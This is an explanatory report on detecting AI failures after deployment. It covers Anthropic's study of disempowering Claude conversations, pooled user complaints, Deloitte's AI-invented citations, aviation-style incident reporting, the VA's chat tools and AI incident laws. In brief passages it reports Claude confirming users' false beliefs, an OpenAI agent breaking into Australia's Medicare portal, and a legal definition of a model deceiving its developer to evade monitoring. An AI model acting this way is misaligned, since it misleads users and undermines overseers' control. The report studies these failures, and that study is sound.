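Anthropic's researchers have looked for a similar effect in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on its consumer website from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could *disempower* a person:

- **Reality distortion:** The person could come to believe something false, for example because Claude confirms that the neighbours are spying on them.
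- **Value judgement distortion:** The person leaves moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** The person hands over decisions or actions that ought to reflect their own values, for example by sending a break-up message that Claude wrote.

A transcript seldom shows what happened to the person afterwards, so the researchers rated the *potential* for each as none, mild, moderate or severe. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated those, and the researchers used Clio to group and summarise the results.

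The most common severe potential was for reality distortion, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Claude rarely invented the false belief and more often endorsed one the user brought, sometimes with the word "CONFIRMED". The user then built on the belief and asked again. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software.

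To check the classifier behind the figure of 1 in 1,300, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Three covered the forms of disempowerment, and four covered conditions that might make it more likely, such as emotional attachment to Claude. Opus gave the same rating as the person in 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level in 96%. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "moderate" would be within one level unless the right answer was "none".

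The larger problem is that severe cases are rare. The 0.076% represents about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated 0.5% of the 110,233 conversations as severe, those errors would make up about 550 of the cases, nearly half. A check of 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. Errors can also lower the figure. In a separate test, the first filter removed about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe for at least one form of distortion. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise. The figure is a reasonable estimate of scale, but a true rate half or twice as high would not be surprising.

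It also leaves out most of what the council would worry about. The classifier's instructions exclude task failures such as wrong calculations and faulty code, so a misread contract would probably not count.

To study ratings, the researchers used a separate dataset of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the average for all rated interactions.

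| Form of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that the distortion had actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | Above average | Well below average |

Users gave higher ratings than usual to conversations that could mislead them or make their decisions for them. Ratings fell when users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, as some did after sending a message Claude had written. People who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversations favourably. In the main sample, most of them expressed no regret, even when they had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

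The below-average results need some caution because the classifier treated expressions of regret as a sign that a harmful action or judgement had occurred, and users who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The result for value judgements is weaker still, since the researchers found no such cases in the main sample of 1.5 million conversations and had no confirmed examples on which to test that classifier. The above-average results are uncertain for other reasons. People who confide in Claude may give higher ratings in general. Each rating also applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more candid answer.

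Changes in who gives ratings can also look like changes in the model. Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June. Claude may have become more agreeable, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Sharma and colleagues also mention that models may be making fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people send ratings to complain about them and personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

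The studies found fairly consistently that users flag failures they can recognise and that soon cause them trouble, such as a wrong dose in a note about their own patient or a message that started a quarrel. Users also tend to reward agreement and reassurance, even when the model agrees with something false. They probably don't respond to a plausible factual error, or they give the answer a thumbs-up for being quick and clear, although none of these studies measured this directly. A fall in satisfaction is worth investigating, but a rise is weak evidence that the answers have improved.

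### Pooling reports from many people

Forty similar complaints are harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding than one. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026, first posted in June 2025), Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a formal system for collecting complaints about a particular AI product and analysing them together. One of their examples is the study of medical scribes, which Jessica Dai also led.

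Anyone the product affects could file a report, including people who have never used it, such as a patient whose doctor uses an AI scribe. The contents of a report depend on the harm. A report about a chatbot might include the conversation and a written explanation, while one about a bank's lending software might include the applicant's age, sex and ethnicity. The hospital could also collect the edit history of each note the scribe writes, which would capture some errors that doctors fix without reporting.

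The organisation that collects the reports then looks for patterns, either by grouping written reports by topic or by testing whether one kind of report is unexpectedly common. It should decide beforehand what result would make it act. The organisation could be the developer, which can change the model, or a customer such as a hospital, which can change how its staff use the model. It could also be an outsider such as a charity, which can do neither but can apply pressure through the press or the courts.

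Suppose several hundred councils use the same contract assistant, which reads the original contract but overlooks later amendments. An officer who gets one wrong notice period sees an isolated mistake. The vendor receives 40 reports and finds that 24 concern amended contracts, although only 30% of questions do. If amendments made no difference, the vendor would expect about 12, and the probability of getting 24 or more would be less than 1 in 10,000.

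That calculation assumes that people report both kinds of failure equally often. Let *q* be the share of questions about amended contracts, and suppose that people are *k* times as likely to report a failure involving one. If the assistant fails equally often on both kinds, the expected share of reports about amended contracts is

kq / (kq + 1 − q)

With *q* = 0.3 and *k* = 3, this is 56%, or between 22 and 23 of the 40 reports. Amended contracts may well go to senior lawyers who check more carefully and complain more readily, so their habits could explain nearly all of the pattern. The vendor should therefore treat the reports as a reason to test the assistant on amended contracts, which would answer the question in an afternoon.

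The US government's vaccine reporting system, for example, collects reports of suspected side effects to help identify any that occur unusually often. Doctors had noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Analysis of the pooled reports later suggested that the higher risk was limited to younger men, which no doctor could have established from a few patients. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Customers get answers, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from studying the complaints as a group.

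They suggest that social media did this pooling by accident in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI could see from likes and reposts that many people had the same problem, and the examples were funny or shocking enough to spread. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines but led to no comparable public response from OpenAI. The problem was also harder to fix than a bad update. A failure that affects a few hundred procurement officers would never go viral.

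The proposal has weaknesses, most of which its authors acknowledge. People can flood a reporting system with false complaints, as they do with online reviews. Others won't notice problems or won't report them. A developer can ignore the findings or keep them private, and an independent organisation may run out of money. The authors know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so the proposal's value is largely unproven.

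### How an outsider found Deloitte's invented references

People who receive a document written with AI's help usually have no thumbs-down button to rate it with, but they may know more about its subject than the person who used the tool. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system behind its rules for suspending jobseekers' welfare payments. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that did not exist.

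In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte explained where the errors came from. Just before delivering the report, its staff gave generative AI tools a list of sources and some draft citations, and asked them to complete and format the citations. They also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. Deloitte said staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The person formatting the citations would have seen neat footnotes and thought the tools had worked.

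The department published the report on 14 August (*Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review*, 2025). Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read a passage that credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He told the press, and *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes him as saying that the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret".

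On 22 August the Australian Financial Review sent questions to Deloitte and the department. The journalist attributed the concerns to an unnamed "welfare academic", according to emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released. Crawford had confirmed that two works listed under her name did not exist. The journalist also named a real article that Deloitte had cited under the wrong title, in support of a kind of system that the article reportedly argued against.

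The errors were found 49 days after the date on the report, but only eight days after it was published. Searching a library catalogue would have shown within minutes that the cited books did not exist, yet neither Deloitte's reviewers nor the department had noticed. Rudge didn't need to check because he knew Crawford's work. If the department had not published the report, the errors might never have been found.

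Rudge suspected AI immediately, but the department had more trouble establishing the cause. Deloitte told the Department of Finance on 2 September that it had informed its client of the "nature and cause" of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the client department, replied on 8 September that Deloitte had never told her department that generative AI was responsible, and asked for the last instalment of the fee back. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) reports that officials at a Senate hearing confirmed a refund of A$97,587 on a A$440,000 contract and admitted that the Department of Finance had learned of the errors from the media.

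In a letter of apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". This is hard to reconcile with its earlier assurance that they had reviewed the AI output in line with company policy. By then Deloitte's chief risk officer had directed a full review, and the department had published a corrected report on 3 October. The department had to replace that version with a further corrected one on 3 February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

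## Near-miss and incident reporting inside organisations

According to Deloitte, its staff corrected some of the AI tools' errors before delivering the report. If they had reported these near misses to whoever ran the project, someone might have looked up every reference in a library catalogue.

Airlines and hospitals ask staff to report near misses, in which something went wrong but caused no harm. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Near misses are often more common than harmful events, and a record of many of them can expose a weakness before it injures anyone.

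Suppose that colleagues at the council catch 19 out of every 20 wrong notice periods but report only a tenth of those they catch, and that each one they miss costs the council a year of unwanted software. Each wrong notice period then has a 9.5% chance of producing a report (95% × 10%) and a 5% chance of producing a loss. Even with so little reporting, the probability that a report arrives before the first loss is 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 5), or about 66%.

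The warning covers only the kinds of failure that people catch, so plausible errors can still go on to cause losses.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The best-known model for this kind of reporting comes from American aviation. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* traces it to an incident at United Airlines in October 1974. United shared the lesson only within the company. That December, a TWA airliner crashed in similar circumstances.

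The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a voluntary reporting programme the following spring. It soon asked NASA, which unlike the FAA can't suspend a pilot's licence, to receive the reports instead. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that this would protect people's anonymity and so increase the flow of information.

A report goes through these steps:

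1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else describes a hazard or mistake on a form and sends it to NASA.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. NASA recruits them from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
3. If the report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still on it. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the names and sends an alert to an organisation that can fix the problem.
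4. The analysts put together reports about the same event and choose which ones to study in detail. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
5. NASA sends back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy of it. It deletes any other details that could identify people and destroys the original report.
6. The anonymous record goes into a public database. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from the reports.

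The returned strip matters because it can spare the reporter a penalty. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against anyone, except in cases of crime or accident. It may still hear about the mistake from another source, such as a controller, and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
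- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days.

This protection is narrower than NASA's word for it, "immunity", might suggest. NASA tells people not to send it reports of accidents or crimes, because it would have to forward them with names attached. Within those limits, the protection gives pilots the strongest reason to file when they suspect that somebody else saw their mistake. It probably also skews the database towards mistakes that could lose someone their certificate, so the number of reports about a hazard is a poor guide to how common it is.

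The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, roughly one for every 278 reports. After one alert about a small problem, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might not see in bad weather. NASA has no authority to correct problems itself, so it could not have ordered the change.

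### What AI deployments have copied

*The Potential of Using Generative AI/NLP to Identify and Analyse Critical Incidents* notes that *To Err Is Human*, the US Institute of Medicine's 1999 report on medical error, called for incident reporting similar to aviation's. Hospitals therefore already have safety-reporting forms, and some have begun adding AI to them.

Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes how two healthcare organisations collect reports of AI problems. MedStar Health, a hospital group, has a place in its safety-reporting system where staff can indicate a problem with AI. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, was introducing a similar flag in March 2026. It had also opened an inbox for AI problems that don't affect safety, and it includes clinicians who understand AI when it reviews reports.

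ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, runs a reporting channel open to staff at any hospital. It has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 ECRI announced an explicit route for reporting AI errors and near misses.

| Feature | Aviation system | MedStar and Duke Health | ECRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | NASA, which cannot punish the reporter | The reporter's employer | An independent non-profit |
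| Confidentiality | NASA deletes names and destroys originals | Not mentioned | Confidential |
| Protection from penalties | Limited waiver from the regulator | Not mentioned | ECRI has no power over employers |
| Expert review | Two analysts read every report | Duke adds clinicians who know AI | Clinical and engineering experts investigate |
| Warnings and feedback | Alerts, newsletter, public database | Not mentioned | Reply to each reporter, hazard reports to makers, hospitals and regulators |

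Hospitals have found it easy to copy the form and the expert reviewers, but harder to separate the people who collect reports from those who hand out penalties, because a hospital would have to give up some control over its own staff. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design decisions. A single employer can approximate this separation by sending reports to an outside body such as ECRI, or to an office that has no part in discipline.

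Neither MedStar nor Duke appears to have published how many AI reports its form has produced, so there is little evidence yet that the forms work. Raj Ratwani, who directs MedStar's human factors research centre, called MedStar's reporting arrangement a "weak solution" that won't catch much, because staff who see a problem may not connect it with AI. MedStar is working towards testing its AI tools at regular intervals instead of waiting for someone to complain.

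ECRI has published a survey but no results from its new channel. Of 124 respondents, mostly people in charge of quality, safety or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, knew of an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. People who answer a survey about AI errors may be unusually interested in them, so the 31% could be too high for hospitals in general. The 35% who were unsure is the more telling figure, because knowing about failures is part of most respondents' jobs.

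In November ECRI said it would work with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is still looking for hospitals to help design the method. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, advised hospitals that buy AI devices to agree on how to notice faults and to name someone with the authority to switch a device off.

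### The veterans' health service

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a health service for veterans, gave its staff AI chat tools without connecting them to its mature safety-reporting system. The VA's inspector general (VA OIG), an independent watchdog, investigated between October 2025 and February 2026.

VA had approved two general-purpose chat tools for work with patient information: VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A doctor could paste in clinical information, ask for a summary or a draft note, and copy the result into the patient's record.

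The US Department of Veterans Affairs' Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) was concerned enough to publish a warning in January 2026, before it had finished its review. *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The department's chief AI officer and the acting head of the National AI Institute, a unit with three staff, drove the health service's AI work through an informal collaboration. They had not coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced AI chat tools for clinical use.

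VA OIG published its full findings in June, in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). It found plenty of evidence that staff were interested in the tools. One Microsoft Teams discussion site, "VA GPT feedback & discussion", had 10,997 active users in the 90 days to 6 January 2026, and a second site had 4,835.

These people were visiting a discussion site, and nobody knows how many of them had used a chat tool on a patient's case. The number of active users is also a poor measure of how much feedback a site receives. The larger site received 1,303 posts and replies in those 90 days, so at most 12% of its active users wrote anything.

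VA could not measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work. The best evidence came from an application in which staff shared prompts. Of 135 prompts, the inspectors classed 79 as clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising and 6 for other purposes. These prompts show that some staff used the tools for patient care, or at least planned to, but not how many, since people who share prompts are likely to be enthusiasts.

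#### No mention of AI in the safety reports

Staff report medical errors and near misses through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VA shares with the Defense Department's health agency. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. VA OIG searched it for mentions of AI and found none.

The form had no category for AI. The patient-safety centre had asked the Defense Health Agency in 2025 to add AI to the list of causes, but no formal decision followed. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors that a safety manager may classify a report by what happened to the patient and miss a chat tool's role. For example, if the tool's summary left out an allergy and the patient received the wrong drug, the manager could file a medication error without learning about the summary. The AI lead called the problem "very tricky" and said, "We don't have the best answer yet."

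VA could not identify AI-assisted notes from patients' records either, because it did not label text that staff had written with AI. If an update made one of the tools drop allergies from its summaries for a week, VA would have no list of that week's AI-assisted notes to recheck.

The inspectors documented no cases of a chat tool harming a patient. They based their concern partly on a study of AI-written clinical documentation. In that study, Asgari and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 1.5% and judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The AI also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences. Those rates come from another setting and may not match VA's tools, but they make it hard to believe that VA's tools made no errors.

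#### The scribe that received safeguards

By contrast, VA classed its Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that drafts appointment notes, as "high-impact" under memorandum M-25-21. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the memorandum in April 2025 to govern federal agencies' use of AI.

Under the memorandum, a use of AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on matters such as health and safety. Its examples include diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. An agency that identifies such a use has to apply minimum safeguards. For the scribe, VA's were:

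- testing before deployment;
- an assessment of its likely impact;
- continuing monitoring of its performance and any harm;
- training for the people who use it;
- human oversight, with someone accountable;
- a consistent way to obtain a remedy or appeal;
- consultation with users and the public.

VA did not classify the chat tools as high-impact, so it did not have to do any of this for them. Yet more than half of the clinical prompts that staff shared were for writing notes, which the scribe also does. A doctor could paste a transcript into VA GPT and get a draft note without the monitoring that applies to the scribe.

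Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that VA classed 215 of the 367 AI uses in its 2025 inventory as high-impact, so it was not generally reluctant to use the label. Chat tools were difficult to classify because they have no single use, and the same tool can produce a birthday message or a discharge summary.

#### The search-engine comparison and the case for fewer barriers

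VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used them. The comparison has some merit, since doctors already look things up online and nobody expects a hospital to test a search engine on every disease before letting doctors use it.

VA OIG called the analogy flawed. A search engine finds links to websites, while a chat tool combines and transforms its sources into new text, such as an entry for the patient's record. This also affects how errors are detected, because following a link shows where a claim came from, while a reader of a finished note has to go back to the transcript to find out that a symptom is missing.

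The leaders also wanted staff to get the tools quickly, and considered some safeguards impractical. One told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That is a fair reading of part of M-25-21, which directs agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation. VA OIG replied that the same memorandum requires risk management proportionate to the expected risks, and that the leaders had overlooked how staff were using the tools.

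The leaders' argument is much stronger against testing in advance than against recording failures afterwards. Nobody can test a general chat tool on everything a doctor might ask, and long delays could push staff towards personal accounts. But adding an entry to a list of causes doesn't slow anyone's access to a chat tool, and the patient-safety centre had already asked for the entry.

A VA official also told Nextgov/FCW, after the January warning, that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care. But Ratwani described simulations in which physicians received AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and when a draft contained an error, 75% of them missed it. He concluded that people in general are bad at this kind of vigilance, so an employer can't always rely on a human reader as a safeguard.

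The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents, then checked its output against the originals. They had time to do that for one investigation, but a doctor with a full clinic may not have time to check AI output this way.

#### What VA has promised

The head of the health service accepted two of VA OIG's three recommendations outright and the third "in principle". All three have a target date of April 2027, fifteen months after the first warning.

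By then VA is supposed to have guidance on which clinical uses of general chat tools it permits, with testing, monitoring and training for each. The patient-safety centre is to update the reporting systems to track AI errors, and plans to add an AI category to a forthcoming version of the joint form. It also intends to check whether AI contributed to an event when it investigates the root cause, and to teach staff to recognise and report events involving AI. The centre already has a seat on VA's subcommittee for assessing AI, and has supplied safety information for the launch of new AI tools.

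These changes are sensible, and the root-cause work may be more useful than the category, because an investigator can ask about AI even if the reporter didn't mention it. Meanwhile, VA's use of AI keeps growing. Robles (2026), in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*, reports that the department is seeking a contract to extend the scribe to more staff.

### What a count of zero can mean

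VA does not know how many AI errors its staff have seen, so the two calculations below use invented rates. They show how a search of 180,000 reports could find nothing.

In the first illustration, AI contributes to 1 in 10,000 reports, so VA would expect 180,000 ÷ 10,000 = 18 such reports a year. If independent events produce an average of *m* reports a year, the probability of a year with none is e^−*m*, which is about 1 in 66 million when *m* = 18. So if staff always mentioned AI when it played a part, a year without any mentions would be strong evidence that AI contributed to far fewer than 1 in 10,000 reports. But if they mentioned it only 5% of the time, VA would expect 0.9 mentions a year, and the probability of a year with none would be 41%.

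**Illustration 2: AI tools make 1,000 errors in a year.** These errors pass through the first three steps of the detection chain.

| Step | Share that passes | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes an error | | 1,000 |
| Someone notices it | 30% | 300 |
| Someone reports it | 10% | 30 |
| The report identifies AI | 5% | 1.5 |

With an average of 1.5 identifiable reports a year, the probability of a year with none is e^−1.5, or 22%. The 30% is slightly more optimistic than the simulations Ratwani described, in which 25% of physicians caught the error.

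The same arithmetic shows how many errors there could be in a year when no report mentions AI. Once the expected number of such reports exceeds about 3, the probability of finding none falls below 5%. If only 0.15% of errors end up as identifiable reports, as in the table, 3 expected reports correspond to 3 ÷ 0.0015 = 2,000 errors. A search that finds nothing would therefore be consistent with anything from no errors to about 2,000. If staff never mentioned AI, finding no reports would set no upper limit on the number of errors.

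The VA's count of zero shows that nobody had learned of an AI error through the reporting system. The count also covers the scribe, which had safeguards but doesn't appear in any of the reports either. The scribe may have caused no safety events during its pilots, or staff may have sent their complaints to the team running the pilots. The count can't show whether the chat tools were safe or at which step cases were lost. Someone would have to check a sample of patients' records to find out.

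How the inspectors searched also matters, but they did not publish their search terms or the period they covered. A simple search for "AI" might miss a report that mentions only "Copilot".

Pennsylvania's result was similar to VA's. Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, explored the state's equivalent database, to which hospitals must report events that cause or could cause harm. The state's Patient Safety Authority (2025) identified very few reports that described AI as a cause or contributing factor. It warned that the true number could be higher, partly because analysts may not recognise AI's involvement unless the reporter names it.

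Joyce and colleagues add that patients and their families, who often detect medical harm first, usually can't see that a hospital used AI. Staff may not know either, if a supplier has added it to software they have used for years. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every AI tool in the organisation. A reviewer who reads that "the summary left out the allergy" could then look up whether AI writes the summaries on that ward, so the reporter would only have to describe what went wrong.

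### Fear of blame

An AI error often looks like the mistake of the person who relied on it. The procurement officer who reports the wrong notice period also admits that they nearly sent a legal notice without opening the contract. A doctor who reports a bad summary may also be admitting that they signed it. If either used a personal account, they also admit that they broke their employer's rules.

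Fear of this kind suppresses reports in hospitals even without AI. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care* ranks a failure to recognise and report harm fifth among the main threats to patient safety in 2026, and a culture of blame eighth. Health workers say that fear of being shamed or disciplined is a key barrier to reporting, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' summary of ECRI's account. ECRI's remedy is a "just culture". It wants hospitals to encourage staff to speak up about AI, and to investigate what they report, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI’s Patient Safety Challenge List*.

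VA's plan could work against this. It includes training staff to report AI errors, but also new guidance with penalties for inappropriate use of generative AI. Employers need some penalties, such as for a doctor who knowingly puts patients' data into an unapproved service. But a doctor who isn't sure which uses count as inappropriate will find it safest to correct the note without reporting the error.

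The FAA's rules offer a way to have both. A council could promise not to discipline anyone who reports an inadvertent mistake with an AI tool within 10 days. The promise would not cover deliberate misuse or repeated violations. Reports could go to the council's internal auditors, who would remove names before the officer's managers saw anything. Some careless people would escape a warning they deserve, but the council would learn about faults in a tool that hundreds of other officers are using.

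In a small team, where colleagues can guess who wrote a report, the promise about discipline matters more than the removal of names.

Staff also stop reporting if nothing seems to come of it. *The Potential of Using Generative AI/NLP to Identify and Analyse Critical Incidents* cites several publications that attribute under-reporting to a lack of direct feedback. ECRI replies to everyone who sends it a report. For the council, a two-line email saying that the supplier has fixed the fault would probably lead to more reports next month than another training session would.

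Hospitals also have reason not to report AI errors. Ratwani points out that contracts for electronic health records typically make the hospital liable when something goes wrong, and he sees the same happening with AI. A hospital that documents an AI error may therefore be collecting evidence against itself. The supplier could correct the fault for every customer, but it has less reason to ask for reports.

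### When the number of reports rises

An organisation that adds an AI category, trains its staff and promises not to punish them should expect more reports. This example starts with the 1,000 errors from the second illustration, but a new category raises the share of reports that identify AI from 5% to 50%. In the last column, the supplier has also improved the tool, so it makes half as many errors.

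| | Before the category | After the category | Category and a better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Noticed (30%) | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| Reported (10% of those) | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Identified as AI | 1.5 | 15 | 7.5 |

Identifiable reports rise fivefold from the first column to the last, although the tool has become twice as safe. An executive who saw only the bottom row might cancel the contract. The table also shows that a category can do little alone. Even if every report identified AI, the organisation would learn of only 30 errors out of 1,000.

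Reports to Pennsylvania's patient safety database rose 9.5% from 2023 to 2024, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania’s patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024*. Reports of serious events rose 7.3%, and reports of events with a high degree of harm rose 1.1%. Regina Hoffman, who heads the state's Patient Safety Authority, welcomed the rise in reporting because "healthy reporting is associated with a culture that supports and prioritizes safety".

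The pattern fits that interpretation. If care had become more dangerous, the worst events should have risen too, whereas better reporting mostly adds minor events and near misses that staff used to leave unreported. The pattern isn't proof, since minor errors can become more common without a rise in serious ones. A safety agency that treats every rise in reports as good news, and would presumably worry about a fall, needs other evidence that could show care getting worse.

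The number of reports also depends on how much activity there is to report on. NASA received 107,879 aviation reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, not because flying had become safer. In Pennsylvania, the total number of reports rose by another 3.6% in 2025, but preliminary figures showed hospitals filing slightly fewer reports per day of patient care.

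Adoption metrics can supply the missing denominator. If the council receives 10 reports about its contract assistant in spring and 20 in autumn, while the number of contract questions rises from 5,000 to 20,000, the rate has halved from 2 to 1 per 1,000 questions. The lower rate could still mean that staff have become worse at reporting problems, but the council won't mistake growth in use for a decline in the assistant's performance.

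VA can't do this calculation for its chat tools until it can count how often they are used in clinical work. If its new category brought in 40 reports during the first year, VA wouldn't know without that count whether they came from 40,000 AI-assisted notes or four million.

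## Reporting duties in law and public incident databases

A hospital or council that learns of an AI error from its staff rarely has to tell anyone else. Laws in the EU, California and New York require reports of AI incidents, but each covers only serious harm or a few kinds of dangerous behaviour by *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
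|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| What they report | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them |
| Must harm have happened? | Yes | For three kinds of incident out of four | For three kinds of incident out of four |
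| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Start | 2 August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

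These state duties all fall on developers. Only the EU Act also gives duties to deployers, and only when they use a system the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring.

### What the laws count as an incident

Under the EU AI Act, a *serious incident* is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The *provider*, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must report it to the national authority that enforces product rules. The European Commission's *Article 73*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, lets a provider send an incomplete report first if it would otherwise miss the deadline.

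The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) confirms that the Act contains no duty to report ordinary incidents. The guidance's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. A recruitment system could therefore become much less accurate overnight, and its provider would not have to report it until the errors caused one of the four results that make an incident serious.

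The harm can be indirect. In one example from the Commission's draft, software misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on it and the patient suffers. Including indirect harm matters because most office AI can do harm only when a person relies on its output. But the draft excludes incidents caused by "unexpected errors by the system-users", so a provider might argue that the doctor should have checked. If the imaging software is itself a medical device, however, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the patient's injury falls under the separate rules for devices.

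The draft's interpretation of the clause on fundamental rights is also narrow. It gives a single wrongly refused loan as an example of indirect harm, but later limits reporting to breaches that interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale. That loan refusal would therefore probably not be reportable, though a credit system that rejected everyone from certain neighbourhoods would be. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had already warned that the threshold for a serious incident would be hard to apply uniformly.

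California's list, which Sidhu and colleagues reproduce, has four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

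Only the last of the four kinds of incident can be reportable before anyone has been harmed. If an agent broke into a public agency's website, as OpenAI's did with Australia's Medicare portal, and nobody was hurt, the incident would not obviously fit any of the four. New York originally planned to tie its definition to disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, but the final law adopts California's wording. A large developer subject to both laws will in practice work to New York's 72-hour deadline rather than California's 15-day one.

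### The EU dates that moved, and the one that didn't

The EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI systems a few days before they were due to start. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

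The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it kept its date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the reporting duty for some product-related systems as having been brought forward, although the law that did so mostly postpones deadlines.

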